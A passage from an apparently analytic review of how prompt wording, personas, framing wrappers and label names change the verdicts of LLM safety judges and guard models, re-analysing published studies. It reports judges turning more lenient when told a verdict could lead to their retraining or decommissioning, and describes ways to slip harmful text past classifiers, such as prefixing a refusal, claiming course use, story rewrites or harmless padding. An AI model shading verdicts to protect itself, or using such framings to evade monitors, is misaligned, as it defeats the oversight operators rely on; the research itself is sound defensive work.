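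The judges often flagged fewer safe answers too, which suggests that their threshold shifted. The table gives d′ and c, calculated from the published HarmBench rates with the borderline responses counted as harmful.

| Judge | Notice | Borderline responses flagged | Safe answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | None | 38.7% | 10.0% | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Retraining | 32.7% | 7.3% | 1.01 | 0.95 |
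| Qwen2.5-72B | Deployment | 34.7% | 7.3% | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 33.1% | 9.4% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Retraining | 26.0% | 6.0% | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Deployment | 23.3% | 8.1% | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 38.7% | 14.0% | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Retraining | 32.7% | 12.0% | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Deployment | 31.3% | 15.4% | 0.53 | 0.75 |

With the retraining notice, d′ hardly changed and c rose for all three judges. With the deployment notice, d′ also fell for the two DeepSeek judges, though 150 responses of each kind are too few to be confident about a change of that size. The labels are also uncertain because Gupta and colleagues deliberately made the borderline responses ambiguous, so a "safe" verdict on some of them may be correct.

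It is also unclear which part of the notice caused the effect. Gupta and colleagues describe adding one sentence about consequences, but each notice also has a heading, "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", and a sentence about the purpose of the evaluation. They did not test a notice of similar length that mentioned no consequences. Threats and rewards both tended to make the judges more lenient, so the judges may have been responding to something the notices had in common.

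### How strong is the evidence of leniency?

Gupta and colleagues make 72 comparisons between a notice and the baseline on HarmBench and WildGuard, a collection of adversarial prompts and responses. The share of unsafe verdicts fell or stayed the same in 58 comparisons, and the researchers calculate that such a result would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

The paper's detailed tables give a slightly different count, with 46 falls, 10 ties and 16 rises. Counting the ties as lenient makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The test assumes that a notice with no effect has a 50% chance of counting as lenient, but the chance is higher because such a notice would also produce ties.

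The comparisons aren't independent either, because they share 24 baseline rates, each used three times. If a baseline was too high by chance, all three notices would seem to make the judge more lenient. Averaging the three notices leaves 24 results, with 17 falls, 5 rises and 2 ties. A one-sided sign test, which ignores the ties, gives a p-value of about 0.008. Even this overstates the evidence, because the three judges read the same responses.

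The effect also depends on the dataset. On HarmBench, 30 of the 36 comparisons showed a fall, and the average change was a fall of 2.7 points. On WildGuard, 16 showed a fall and 13 showed a rise, and the average change was a fall of 0.5 points. The evidence for leniency is therefore fairly good on HarmBench but weak on WildGuard.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of these explanations for signs that the judge had considered the notice, using terms such as "retrain" and "decommission", and found no matches. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the notice's influence. But a keyword search can miss paraphrases, and the lack of any matches is surprising because the list included ordinary words, such as "consequence" and "production", that would probably appear occasionally in thousands of explanations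 about harmful content. The search may have been faulty, and checking some of the explanations by hand would help to rule that out.

### Telling the judge what somebody else concluded

An added sentence can also make a judge harsher. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that decide whether a software agent completed its task. The judges could run code and inspect files to check the agent's work. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. In the worst case, the note overturned 40% of the verdicts a judge had previously got right.

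This result is easier to interpret than the effect of the consequence notices because automatic checks supplied the correct answers, and Brown and colleagues took the majority of three runs both with and without the note. False claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success on four of the five datasets. Together with the effect of the consequence notices, this suggests that extra text doesn't consistently make judges more lenient or more strict.

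A note stating that the work contained a certain kind of error influenced the judges much more than a note telling them to check for that error. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length. These judges assessed success rather than harm, but safety reviewers can receive similar information, such as the verdict of a cheaper classifier that screened the content first.

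### Expert, strict and political personas

Zhang's expert persona had little effect, but personas that give the judge an attitude or point of view lowered some models' performance in *SLMJury* (2026). The paper tested small models that grade whether answers are correct. A lenient persona reduced the performance of Llama-3.1-8B by 10.2%, and a strict one reduced that of Phi-4-mini by 11.9% when the model had room for long reasoning. The most stable judge, Qwen3-14B, varied by only 0.08% across six personas. However, the lenient prompt changed the grading standard as well as the framing. It told the judge to give partial credit, so a judge that followed it would probably accept more wrong answers.

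In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested hate speech moderation by models given political personas. They had six models answer a political questionnaire while playing each of 200,000 invented personas. For each model, they then selected 400 personas with extreme positions and used them in moderation prompts.

Adding a persona to the prompt barely changed accuracy, which for Qwen2.5-32B was 80.8% without a persona and 81.3% with one. But some personas made a model flag more content than others did. Llama-3.1-70B detected 73.8% of hateful posts with authoritarian right-wing personas and 83.5% with libertarian left-wing ones. The published precision figures imply that the false alarm rate also rose, from about 20% to 24%. Most of the difference therefore comes from a lower threshold for flagging posts, although d′, which measures how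 well the model separates hateful posts from others, also rose slightly, from about 1.5 to 1.7.

A simple threshold shift could not explain the results for posts attacking political groups. All 688 were hateful, so a higher rate in the table means more correct detections.

| Model | Target of the post | Flagged with left-wing persona | Flagged with right-wing persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Left-wingers | 60.5% | 42.0% |
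| Llama-3.1-8B | Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

With a left-wing persona, the smaller model flagged more posts, whichever side they attacked. The larger model flagged more attacks on the persona's own side, as did Qwen2.5-32B. Average accuracy would hide this problem, because more detections for one group could offset fewer for another. The test included no harmless posts, so it does not show how the personas affected false alarms.

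The effect may depend on the model and the material. An earlier study of hateful memes, *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), found no correlation between a persona's politics and its verdicts. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) found that, for all six minority groups tested, a persona from the group under attack identified hate speech more accurately than an outsider persona. More detailed personas improved accuracy overall and narrowed the gap in error rates between insiders and outsiders.

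### Several wordings, and what they cost

Zhang recommends that benchmarks publish their exact judge prompt and consider reporting results across several wordings. Publishing the prompt takes almost no effort, but running 12 prompts requires 12 times as many judgements, about 28,800 here instead of 2,400. The resulting range would show that a score depends on the wording, but not which score is right.

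An operator who has to block or allow each message can combine the answers to several prompts into one verdict. Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026) tested such prompt ensembles in *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*. Their task was to predict whether people of a given race and gender (the persona) would find a social media post offensive, so changing the persona changed the question and its correct answer.

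Each model received four prompts. One had no persona, one named a persona, one used a persona prompt that another model had refined, and one described the persona's values. Simply naming the persona gave significantly better results than the default prompt in 34 of 64 combinations of model and persona, and worse results in 7. No prompt was best in every case.

Atil and colleagues then trained a small classifier to combine the four yes-or-no verdicts. It learned which of the 16 possible patterns of verdicts usually meant that a post was offensive. It did significantly better than the default prompt in 58 of the 64 combinations and worse in none. In 40 combinations it also did better than a vote weighted by each prompt's accuracy, and in 3 it did worse.

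This approach requires four model calls for every post, plus labelled examples for each persona. Atil and colleagues used 20% of their data to train the combiner and another 10% for validation. An unweighted vote needs no labels, but it helps only if the prompts lead to different mistakes. If the prompts differ mainly in strictness, as Zhang's may have, voting would result in an intermediate threshold without separating the two classes any better.

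Disagreement among models can also help an operator decide which cases to send to human reviewers. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the majority among nine models was the best inexpensive predictor of which verdicts would later change under pressure. The operator would have to pay for several models to judge each item, but would need human reviewers only for the disputed ones.

Some influences on a judge's verdict are easier to remove than to correct. Brown and colleagues found that simple countermeasures reduced the harm from false notes but never eliminated it, and also made judges ignore notes that would have corrected a mistake. Gupta and colleagues suggest simply leaving the consequences of a verdict out of the judge's prompt.

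An operator who needs to edit the prompt can use a labelled test set to check whether the threshold has moved. If a guard model outputs a score, the operator can then adjust the threshold until the false-alarm rate returns to its previous level, but a judge that returns only a verdict has to be corrected by changing the wording again.

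## Does the presentation of harmful content change whether it is caught?

People trying to get harmful content past a classifier usually can't edit the classifier's prompt, but they can choose how to present the content. They might describe a request as professional work or academic research, set it inside a story, or surround it with apologies and warnings. Anthropic's November 2025 report on the GTG-1002 espionage campaign says the operators presented their work to Claude as legitimate security testing. Claude was carrying out the work rather than screening messages, so the case shows that attackers use this kind of framing but not how often it gets past a classifier.

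A stated purpose sometimes justifies a different verdict on a request, since a policy may allow a locksmith to ask things that a burglar may not. A chatbot's replies are a cleaner test of whether presentation affects detection, because a reassuring introduction doesn't make harmful instructions any less usable.

### Adding text around an unchanged reply

*Style Over Substance* tested whether presentation affects detection, using 600 chatbot replies from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of attacks on chatbots. Half gave harmful help and half were refusals. The researchers wrote nine short passages, which they call wrappers, to place before or after a reply, and checked that every byte of the original reply was still there. Six wrappers were meant to make the harmful replies sound safe, and the other three were meant to make the refusals sound dangerous.

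Five wrappers were tone-only, meaning they added only commentary, such as a disclaimer or a reflection on ethics. The other four were claim-adding, meaning they also made a new claim, such as that the material was for a university course. One of these four put a brief refusal before the harmful text.

The table shows the results for harmful replies. The flip rate here is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong when a wrapper was added. The last column shows how often a judge gave inconsistent verdicts when it classified the same text three times.

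| Judge | Worst tone-only wrapper | Course framing | Refusal first | Inconsistent on repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | 4.8% | 1.0% | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 3.6% | 12.3% | 8.3% | 0.3% |
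| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Most judges hardly changed their verdicts, but two had serious weaknesses. The refusal wrapper reduced the share of harmful replies that GPT-4o-mini caught from 97% to 78%, and course framing reduced Llama Guard 4's share from 92% to 81%. The wrapper that most affected each of these judges had much less effect on the other. The eighth judge was a simple program that looked for refusal phrases. When a wrapper was added to say that the requested information would follow, the program flagged as unsafe every refusal it had previously passed.

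The repeated runs are the control for random disagreement. DeepSeek-Chat's verdicts varied between repeated runs more often than any wrapper changed them, so its flips may all be noise. The control is fairly strict, because three runs have more chances to disagree than the two verdicts compared in a flip. Llama Guard 4's service did not allow repeated runs on the original replies, so its inconsistency rate comes from wrapped replies.

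Random disagreement between runs can't explain the two large effects, so an operator could not fix these errors by running the judge again. With the refusal wrapper, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts became less consistent, varying between runs on 10% of replies, but taking the majority of three verdicts only reduced its flip rate from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 made the same mistake all three times on 11.9% of the replies with course framing.

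### Tone matters less than claims

Wrappers that changed only the tone flipped an average of 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. Wrappers that added claims flipped an average of 6.2% and 5.3%, respectively. For the other language models, tone-only wrappers flipped at most 0.6% on average.

Even the small figures for tone-only wrappers overstate the danger, because they leave out verdicts that a wrapper corrected. When a closing warning said the material was dangerous, Llama Guard 4 flagged 16 harmful replies it had missed and still caught every one it had caught before. The researchers tested whether each wrapper changed verdicts mainly in one direction, correcting for the number of wrappers they tried. All four significant results for tone-only wrappers were improvements, and the wrappers that significantly reduced detection all made claims.

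The evidence that tone alone can hide harm is therefore weak. The best example is the reflection on ethics, after which GPT-4o-mini missed 14 harmful replies it had previously caught and caught 5 it had previously missed. Its verdicts changed more than they did with repetition, but not clearly in one direction.

The harmful text was still there when a message included a refusal or a stated purpose, though a critic could object that these additions change what the message says. Human labels confirmed that 90 of 100 sampled flips were errors by the judge. In the other 10, the benchmark had labelled a reply as a refusal, but the annotator found harmful content in it. This check is limited because 51 of the 100 flips came from the phrase-matching program and one of the two annotators was an author.

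GPT-4o-mini's weakness also depended on its instructions. Its general prompt already included a warning that a reply can contain a refusal followed by harmful detail. A shorter prompt, with instructions to ignore tone and framing and consider only usable harmful content, reduced the flip rate for the refusal wrapper to 1.7%. The two prompts differ in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference lowered the rate.

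The large effects also varied by topic. The refusal wrapper flipped 46% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on disinformation but none of its 17 on malware. Course framing flipped 35% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts on privacy but none of its 15 on malware. The researchers suggest that framing blends in better with prose than with code. The malware samples are too small to show that framing doesn't affect these judges' verdicts on that topic. If course framing flipped malware verdicts at Llama Guard 4's average rate, a sample of 15 would still show no flips about one time in seven.

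### Threshold shifts caused by style

*Style Over Substance* put its reassuring wrappers only on harmful replies, so it can't show whether they would also have reduced false alarms. An earlier experiment in *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured both missed harmful replies and false alarms. It had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies as bullet points, formal news or a story. People who labelled the rewritten replies agreed with at least 99% of the original labels.

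Bullet points made little difference, and the news style mainly affected one judge. The story style had the largest effects. The table shows its published rates, with d′ and c calculated from them.

| Judge | Style | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | Original | 88% | 22% | 1.95 | −0.20 |
| HarmBench's judge | Story | 64% | 14% | 1.44 | 0.36 |
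| ShieldGemma | Original | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| ShieldGemma | Story | 30% | 4% | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| WildGuard | Original | 98% | 12% | 3.23 | −0.44 |
| WildGuard | Story | 88% | 6% | 2.73 | 0.19 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Original | 96% | 12% | 2.93 | −0.29 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Story | 98% | 18% | 2.97 | −0.57 |

The false-negative rate (the share of harmful replies missed) rose most for HarmBench's judge, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, with an increase of 0.24. Three of the judges flagged fewer replies, both harmful and harmless, as they would if their threshold for flagging had risen. Llama Guard 3 flagged slightly more of both. HarmBench's judge and WildGuard may also have become worse at telling harmful replies from harmless ones, an ability measured by d′, but a single reply changes these rates by 2 percentage points. WildGuard's original d′ is especially uncertain because the judge missed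 only one harmful reply.

Eiras and colleagues also tested replies with harmless answers added before and after them. With these additions, WildGuard labelled every reply safe, including the harmful ones. HarmBench's judge, which the story style had affected most, missed no more harmful replies than it had without the additions. Robustness to one kind of presentation is therefore weak evidence of robustness to another.

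A shift like this is worse when an attacker causes it, because an attacker reframes only harmful content. In the example from the first section, harmful messages have a mean score of 2 and the classifier flags anything above 1. If framing lowers every harmful score by half a point, d′ effectively falls from 2 to 1.5. Detection drops from 84% to 69%, while the false-alarm rate on ordinary users' messages stays at 16%. The operator can restore the detection rate by lowering the threshold to 0.5, but the false-alarm rate then rises to 31%.

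### Why an apology can look safe

Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so a judge model may learn to associate apologies with safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested this with 11 judge models that chose the safer of two replies or declared a tie. In one test, the two replies were identical except that one began with an apology. The correct answer was always a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo had a net preference of 97% for the reply with the apology. Command R had a net preference of 49% for the reply without it, and Command R Plus had almost no preference.

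The effect was much smaller when the replies came from two different chatbots. Adding an apology to all of one chatbot's replies changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. Even a slight preference can decide every comparison between otherwise identical replies, but real replies usually differ in more important ways. These judges were comparing replies, so neither figure can be used to predict how often an apology would change a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict. But the result makes it more plausible that GPT-4o-mini treated the opening refusal as a sign of safety.

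### Guard models on newly written prompts

Experiments on requests are harder to interpret. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on prompts from public datasets and on 145 new ones. Of the new prompts, 47 presented a request as research and 28 as business. Others used emotional appeals, fiction or direct attempts to override the rules.

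Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but reached only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. The guards' average error rate was 96.8% for business framing and 76.6% for research framing, compared with between 8.9% and 27.8% for the JailbreakBench categories. Young concludes that guards rely on surface patterns, that high benchmark scores can mislead, and that operators should choose a guard mainly for how well it generalises.

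However, the new prompts differ from the public ones in framing, novelty, and their mix of harmful and harmless items. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 are harmful, compared with about 800 of the 1,300 public ones. A guard that passes almost everything will therefore score much higher on the public prompts than on the new ones, even if it is equally poor at catching harm in both.

The last two columns below correct for this, with estimates from the published figures of the share of harmful prompts each guard caught. The estimates are ranges because Young does not report how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guard passed.

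| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

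Qwen3Guard did detect harmful content less often in the new prompts, catching only about a third of the harmful ones compared with nine in ten of the harmful public prompts. But the mix of prompts can account for LlamaGuard-3-8B's entire 26-point gap and for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and misclassified a third of the harmless ones. Its small gap is therefore a poor reason to choose it over Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, which caught about as many of the new harmful prompts and misclassified fewer harmless ones.

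The dataset's stated total of 1,445 prompts also conflicts with the table that describes it, whose rows add up to 1,545. The extra 100 are harmless prompts. The accuracy figures fit the smaller total, and the number of harmful prompts is the same either way, so the mismatch does not affect the estimates above.

### Framing, novelty or a different idea of harm?

Even for Qwen3Guard, the comparison can't show how much of the drop comes from framing, because Young did not test the same request with and without a professional or academic purpose. Training on known attacks could also have raised the scores on public prompts, as Young acknowledges.

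Some misses may not be mistakes under a guard's own policy. Several published examples of the new prompts ask for safety or defensive information that many operators would allow. Others try to get a refund against a shop's rules, which falls outside the usual harm categories. Annotators agreed closely on the labels (Cohen's κ of 0.89), but that doesn't mean each guard was meant to enforce the same rules. Young also notes a possible bias towards attack styles that seemed likely to succeed.

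Zaratiana and colleagues found that several of the harmful prompts GLiGuard missed placed the request in an elaborate story or role-play, and they also describe hypothetical and academic framing. These misses are consistent with framing affecting detection, but we can't tell from them how many similarly framed prompts the classifier caught. Some apparent misses were harmless phrases mislabeled as harmful, or fragments that only made sense with the rest of the conversation.

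Researchers could settle whether framing changes detection by testing a guard on the same harmful requests written plainly and with several kinds of framing, if people labelled every version. They would also need to test harmless requests with the same framing, to check whether the guard simply flags less of anything described as research.

### Seven templates for the same guards

Young also varied the guards' own prompts, running five models on the whole dataset with seven templates. Six templates followed the formats of particular guards and one was generic.

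| Guard model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8% | 86.8% | 1.0 points |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1% | 82.3% | 1.2 points |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.1% | 62.4% | 3.3 points |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 54.3% | 61.1% | 6.8 points |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 48.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 points |

The ranges for the first two guards are close to what repeating the same test might produce, since accuracy with each guard's usual template differed by up to 0.8 points between the main test and this one. ShieldGemma-2B's range is far too large to explain this way. Even where accuracy is stable, some verdicts may have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

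Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied least across templates but fell most on the new prompts, which contradicts Young's suggestion that a guard's stability across templates may indicate how well it generalises. Operators therefore have to test changes to the guard's instructions separately from changes to the content.

Some content also led guards to answer the user instead of giving a verdict. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Young calls this a security risk because the answers could be harmful. If users never see the guard's output, the more immediate problem is that the operator must decide what to do without a verdict.

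### Harmless text with alarming words

Presentation can also cause classifiers to flag harmless content. For example, a question about killing a process on a computer contains a violent word but is harmless. XSTest, a test set by Röttger and colleagues, contains many such prompts, and researchers now use it to measure false alarms in guard models.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a similar test called NotInject for classifiers that detect attempts to hijack a chatbot's instructions. They listed words that are common in such attacks but rare in ordinary prompts, such as "ignore", and had people with security expertise check the list. They then used a language model to write 339 harmless prompts, each containing one, two or three of the words. Four open-source detectors wrongly flagged more than 40% of the prompts.

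Li and Liu compare this with 50% for random guessing, but that isn't a meaningful baseline for a test with only harmless items, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 and a commercial detector did well on NotInject partly because they flag fewer prompts overall, so they also missed more real attacks.

The problem persists in more recent guards. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 guard models on PHTest, another set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The table compares some of the false-alarm rates with average results on six other datasets. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a guard ranks harmful items above harmless ones across all thresholds.

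| Guard model | PHTest prompts flagged | Average F1 | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6.8% | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 12.1% | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 19.8% | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| WildGuard | 23.0% | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1% | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ShieldGemma has a low false-alarm rate but a very low F1, because it misses much of the harmful content at the standard threshold. Llama Guard 4 shows the same pattern less severely. Lek and colleagues' LLaDA-Guard has the same average F1 as WildGuard but flags about half as many PHTest prompts.

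LLaDA-Guard does not predict a verdict word directly. It estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and how likely it would be if it were safe, then compares the two:

score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

A positive score means that "unsafe" explains the text better. Every word contributes to the score, which should make it harder for one alarming phrase to determine the verdict. Lek and colleagues found some support for this when they revealed prompts a little at a time. When a suspicious phrase appeared, other guards often jumped from low confidence to near certainty that the prompt was unsafe, while LLaDA-Guard's score changed more gradually. LLaDA-Guard also raised no false alarms on NotInject, where three other guards became more likely to flag prompts as the number of trigger words increased. LLaDA-Guard's developers ran these tests themselves. *Efficient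 Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a 4% false-alarm rate on XSTest for a guard called LR-GUARD, which was also tested by its own developers.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested whether raising the threshold can fix false alarms in detectors of hijacking attempts. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of 872 harmless security-related prompts from public sources. Shire and Kim then tried every threshold for three types of detector that they had trained themselves, and none gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of those harmless prompts. The best type still flagged 23% on average, so these detectors did not distinguish harmless prompts from attacks well enough for a different threshold to solve the problem.

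Training on more harmless examples that resemble attacks almost eliminated false alarms on harmless prompts written for the benchmark, but many remained on harmless prompts from public sources. A developer who tested only on prompts similar to the new training examples would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

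## Do the names of verdicts and categories matter?

Developers train chat models extensively on what counts as safe, so words such as "safe" and "unsafe" already have meanings for a model before it reads any policy. If an operator's policy sets a different boundary between the two, a judge may still apply the meanings it learned in training. The names of harm categories could cause the same problem.

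### Understanding the content and applying the policy

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges: ten general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three safety classifiers (Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard).

They divide a judgement into two steps. The judge first has to understand the content, which means working out what kind of harm a message touches on, if any, and how severe it is. It then has to apply the policy to that description. If x is the message and s the policy, then:

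verdict = g(h(x), s)

Here h stands for understanding the content and g for applying the policy. A judge fails at h if it doesn't recognise a slang word for a drug, and at g if it recognises a request as sexual but doesn't apply a rule about sexual content.

To test g, Alloula and colleagues keep the messages fixed and change the policy from s to s′. They call the resulting flip rate steerability:

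steerability = (1/N) × Σ 1[verdict on xᵢ under s′ ≠ verdict on xᵢ under s]

The bracket equals 1 if the two verdicts on a message differ and 0 if they match, and N is the number of messages. Some verdicts should change here, so a low flip rate can be a fault. Like any flip rate, steerability doesn't show whether the right verdicts changed, so the researchers also measured accuracy under each policy. They could work out the correct verdicts because annotators had recorded each message's category and severity.

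### Judges changed too few verdicts

The largest of the researchers' own test sets contained 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The base policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. It generally treated neutral information about these subjects as safe and more serious content as unsafe.

Removing this policy from the prompt changed average accuracy by no more than about 2 percentage points, apparently because the judges' default standard of safety was already close to the base policy. A benchmark with a conventional policy therefore can't distinguish a judge that follows the policy in its prompt from one that ignores it.

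Alloula and colleagues then tried two altered policies. The swap policy made everything about self-harm safe and everything about sex unsafe. The any-mention policy made even neutral information unsafe, including a question about where to find help for self-harm. The judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5% on average, and accuracy fell by up to 15 points. Some of the changes may also have been random, because the formula, unlike Weng and colleagues' excess flip rate, doesn't subtract the disagreement between repeated runs.

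GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable judges, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least. Judges that adapted to one altered policy tended to adapt to the other, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. But steerability wasn't consistently related to accuracy, so an operator can't use ordinary benchmark scores to find an adaptable judge.

### Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with neutral classes

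In another version of the test, the judges sorted messages into Category 1 and Category 2, and the prompt never mentioned safety. Accuracy under the base policy stayed about the same. Under the altered policies, steerability more than doubled, although the judges still changed too few verdicts.

Some of the extra changes were wrong. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judges' accuracy on safe items and their accuracy on unsafe items. Guessing would score about 50%.

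| Material judged | Swap policy, safe/unsafe | Swap policy, neutral | Any-mention policy, safe/unsafe | Any-mention policy, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | 57.5% | 68.1% | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Multilingual prompts with replies | 68.9% | 69.3% | 68.4% | 49.4% |
| Prompts with recent terms | 62.5% | 64.3% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| Prompts with recent terms, with replies | 66.8% | 69.0% | 62.1% | 69.4% |

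On Sorry-Bench, a public benchmark of chatbots' answers to unsafe requests, neutral classes improved balanced accuracy by 2.5 and 3.7 points under two other altered policies. Across all ten comparisons, neutral classes did better in eight, and the median gain was 2 points. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 19 points to the level of guessing, and it is unclear why.

The experiment also doesn't show that the labels alone caused the improvement, because the neutral prompt rewrites the rules as well. The original prompt describes low and high severity for most categories and separately says that high severity is unsafe. The neutral prompt spells out, topic by topic, which content belongs in Category 1 and which in Category 2. A judge might follow these instructions better because they are more direct. The similar scores under the base policy don't rule this out, since the judges did just as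 well there with no policy at all. A cleaner test would keep the topic-by-topic rules and change only the two answer words.

### A policy about ball sports

Alloula and colleagues also checked whether the judges could follow an unusual definition of "unsafe" at all. Under their control policy, any mention of a ball sport was unsafe and everything else was safe. The test set had 240 prompts with chatbot replies. Of the replies, 100 were about ball sports, 40 about other sports and 100 about unrelated subjects such as photosynthesis.

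Most judges scored above 95%, though Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron did significantly worse. The prompt still asked for "safe" or "unsafe", so these words alone do not stop a judge from following a strange policy.

The researchers then applied the ball-sports policy to the multilingual prompts. None mentioned sport, so the correct verdict was always "safe", even for hateful or sexual content. Most judges got this right, but the Claude models, Nemotron and the small multilingual model Tiny Aya were wrong on more than 15% of the prompts.

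This result complicates the explanation that judges cannot set aside their trained idea of safety. Most of them set it aside when the policy was about something other than safety, but they changed too few verdicts when a familiar policy treated some categories differently. A small change to a familiar policy may be harder to follow than a completely new policy. Tests that remove or reorder individual rules examine this more directly.

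### How trained odds could outweigh a policy

Alloula and colleagues suggest that a judge combines its training with the policy roughly as Bayes' rule combines a prior belief with new evidence. In terms of odds:

final odds = odds from training × strength of the policy as evidence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training has given a judge odds of 99 to 1 that a certain kind of message is "unsafe". The operator's policy classifies such messages as safe, which counts as evidence of 20 to 1 for "safe". The final odds are 99 to 20, so the judge still gives "unsafe" an 83% chance. If the labels are Category 1 and Category 2 instead, training may not favor either one. In that case the judge starts from even odds, and the same policy leaves about a 5% chance for the category that stands for "unsafe".

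| Odds from training for "unsafe" (invented) | Policy evidence for "safe" (invented) | Final chance of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 83% |
| 5 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 20% |
| 1 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 5% |
| 99 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 9% |

The last row could explain the ball-sports result, since a simple policy with no familiar categories might count as much stronger evidence. But if the strength of the evidence can be chosen after the result is known, this explanation can fit almost any result.

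The experiment doesn't establish that judges work this way, because Alloula and colleagues recorded verdicts, not the probabilities behind them. They use the verdicts given without a definition as a stand-in for the judge's prior, but these show only which label the judge favours, not how strongly. Using a model whose label probabilities are available, researchers could measure the odds with and without a policy and check whether the policy shifts them by a similar factor under both sets of labels.

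### Explaining new slang to the judge

To test the other step, understanding the content, the researchers wrote 194 English prompts that used terms or referred to events from after July 2024, close to many of the judges' training cut-offs. Every judge classified these prompts with and without short explanations of the terms and events. For example, one explanation was that "learn Chinese" is a taunt aimed at underperforming athletes, implying they will end up playing in China.

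The explanations raised F1 by an average of 0.06, or about 10%. The gain was 0.09 for gpt-oss, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. Shuffling the explanations so that each prompt came with an irrelevant one did not notably lower performance. Explanations of regional terms in the multilingual prompts gave no consistent benefit, probably because most judges already knew the terms.

Judges changed their verdicts more often on prompts containing words that are rare in web text. This fits the idea that they rely on new information mainly where their knowledge is limited, but word frequency is a rough measure of knowledge. "Learn Chinese", for example, uses common words with a new meaning. No judge changed its verdict on that prompt when given the explanation, although the verdict may not have needed to change.

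Judges that made more use of explanations were not reliably more steerable. An operator could therefore add a glossary to help a judge keep up with slang, but would have to test separately whether the judge follows the policy.

### When category names are part of the input

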